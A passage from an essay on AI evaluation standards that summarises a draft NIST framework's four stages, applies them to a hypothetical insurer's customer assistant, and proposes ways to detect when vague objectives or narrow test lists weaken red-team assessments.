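NIST goes further in the draft of AI 200-2 by leaving the objective to the organization as well. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the names of the draft's four stages. The insurer might go through them like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The insurer decides what it needs to know, such as whether one customer can learn about another's policy, and organizes the evaluation around that question.
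2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and builds the tests. It might choose a red team exercise followed by a repeatable test of 50 joint policies.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the results.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for the decision to launch, and questions whether they support that decision.

NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. An organization tests its system with Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to the concepts it wants to measure. The insurer might treat the red team exercise as an Event and a program that searches replies for mentions of a rare musical instrument as a Tool. Both would produce data on disclosure to other customers.

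According to Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being good once people treat it as a target. A developer who tunes a system to do well on a benchmark may learn little about how it will behave in real use. NIST therefore recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. Marks welcomes this but expects auditors and executives to press for a standard process anyway. He warns compliance departments against turning the framework into another checklist.

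NIST asked for comments on whether the framework is flexible enough and which kinds of evaluation it handles badly. It does not appear to have published a revision since the comment period ended in October 2026.

The objection about vague objectives is more serious here than for Part 8, because the organization under pressure to launch also chooses the question. The insurer's managers could ask whether the assistant answers common questions politely, design an excellent test of that, and complete all four stages without anyone looking for leaks, which a committee would at least have put on its test list.

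A precise objective causes a different problem. Suppose the insurer aims to reduce wrong answers about joint policies from 40% to below 1%. The engineers reach the target, the managers report success every quarter, and nobody returns to the first stage to ask whether customers now face some other risk. Completing the fourth stage honestly should prevent this, since somebody has to question what the result proves. Marks would have that person ask what the organization wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, what limited the results and what it didn't test. These are good questions, but the product's own managers shouldn't answer them.

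Part 8 protects better against an organization that avoids awkward questions, while AI 200-2 protects better against an outdated list. An organization could use both by taking its minimum list of concerns from Part 8 and designing its tests with NIST's four stages.

### How to tell whether a standard is failing

If objectives are too vague, teams that claim to have met them will produce work of very uneven quality. A standards body could check this by giving four firms the same assistant with ten planted flaws, all within the objectives. If the firms found nine, eight, three and one, and all four had met the requirements on paper, weak exercises could pass under the standard. A buyer could run a cheaper check by hiring another tester for two days after an exercise. If she quickly found a serious leak that the first team should have covered, the buyer would have reason to doubt the objective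 or the assessor.

Evidence that a list has become too narrow would take longer to appear. Suppose an assessor has 100 published prompts about disclosure and 100 private ones about the same harm, written by different people. In the first year, an assistant passes 80 of each. In the second, it passes 98 of the published prompts and 82 of the private ones. The developer has mostly fitted the assistant to the published prompts, so the published score now overstates how much safer the assistant has become.

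The private prompts would still cover only harms that the assessor had thought of. To tell whether testers look for other harms, a standards body would have to compare the findings in conforming reports with the incidents that customers report later. If nearly all the findings fall under listed concerns but most of the incidents don't, testers are probably looking only for what is listed. Session records would give an earlier warning, because they show how often testers left their charters to follow something unexpected. If a firm's testers never did so in 200 sessions, its client should find out why.

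Comparing two teams' findings can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one firm finds eight flaws, another finds six, and two flaws appear in both reports. The second firm found two of the first firm's eight, or a quarter. If its six findings are also a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 24 in total. Together the firms found 12 different flaws, so roughly half remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

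The estimate assumes that the firms searched independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. A shared checklist would undermine both assumptions. If each firm worked down the same list and found six flaws, five in common, the estimated total would be about seven. The firms would appear to have found everything, even if the list left out a whole class of harm. Strong agreement between two teams is reassuring only if they chose their tests separately.

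An experiment would provide the most direct evidence. Researchers could give 60 testers the same assistant and the same amount of time. A third would receive a one-sentence objective, a third a detailed list of tests, and a third the same list with half their time free for exploration. Judges who didn't know which group each tester was in would count the distinct serious flaws each tester found and mark which ones the list covered. If the testers with only the list found fewer unlisted flaws than the others, the list would be narrowing their search. If many testers with the one-sentence objective found no serious flaws while those with the list found some, the objective would be too vague to guide them.
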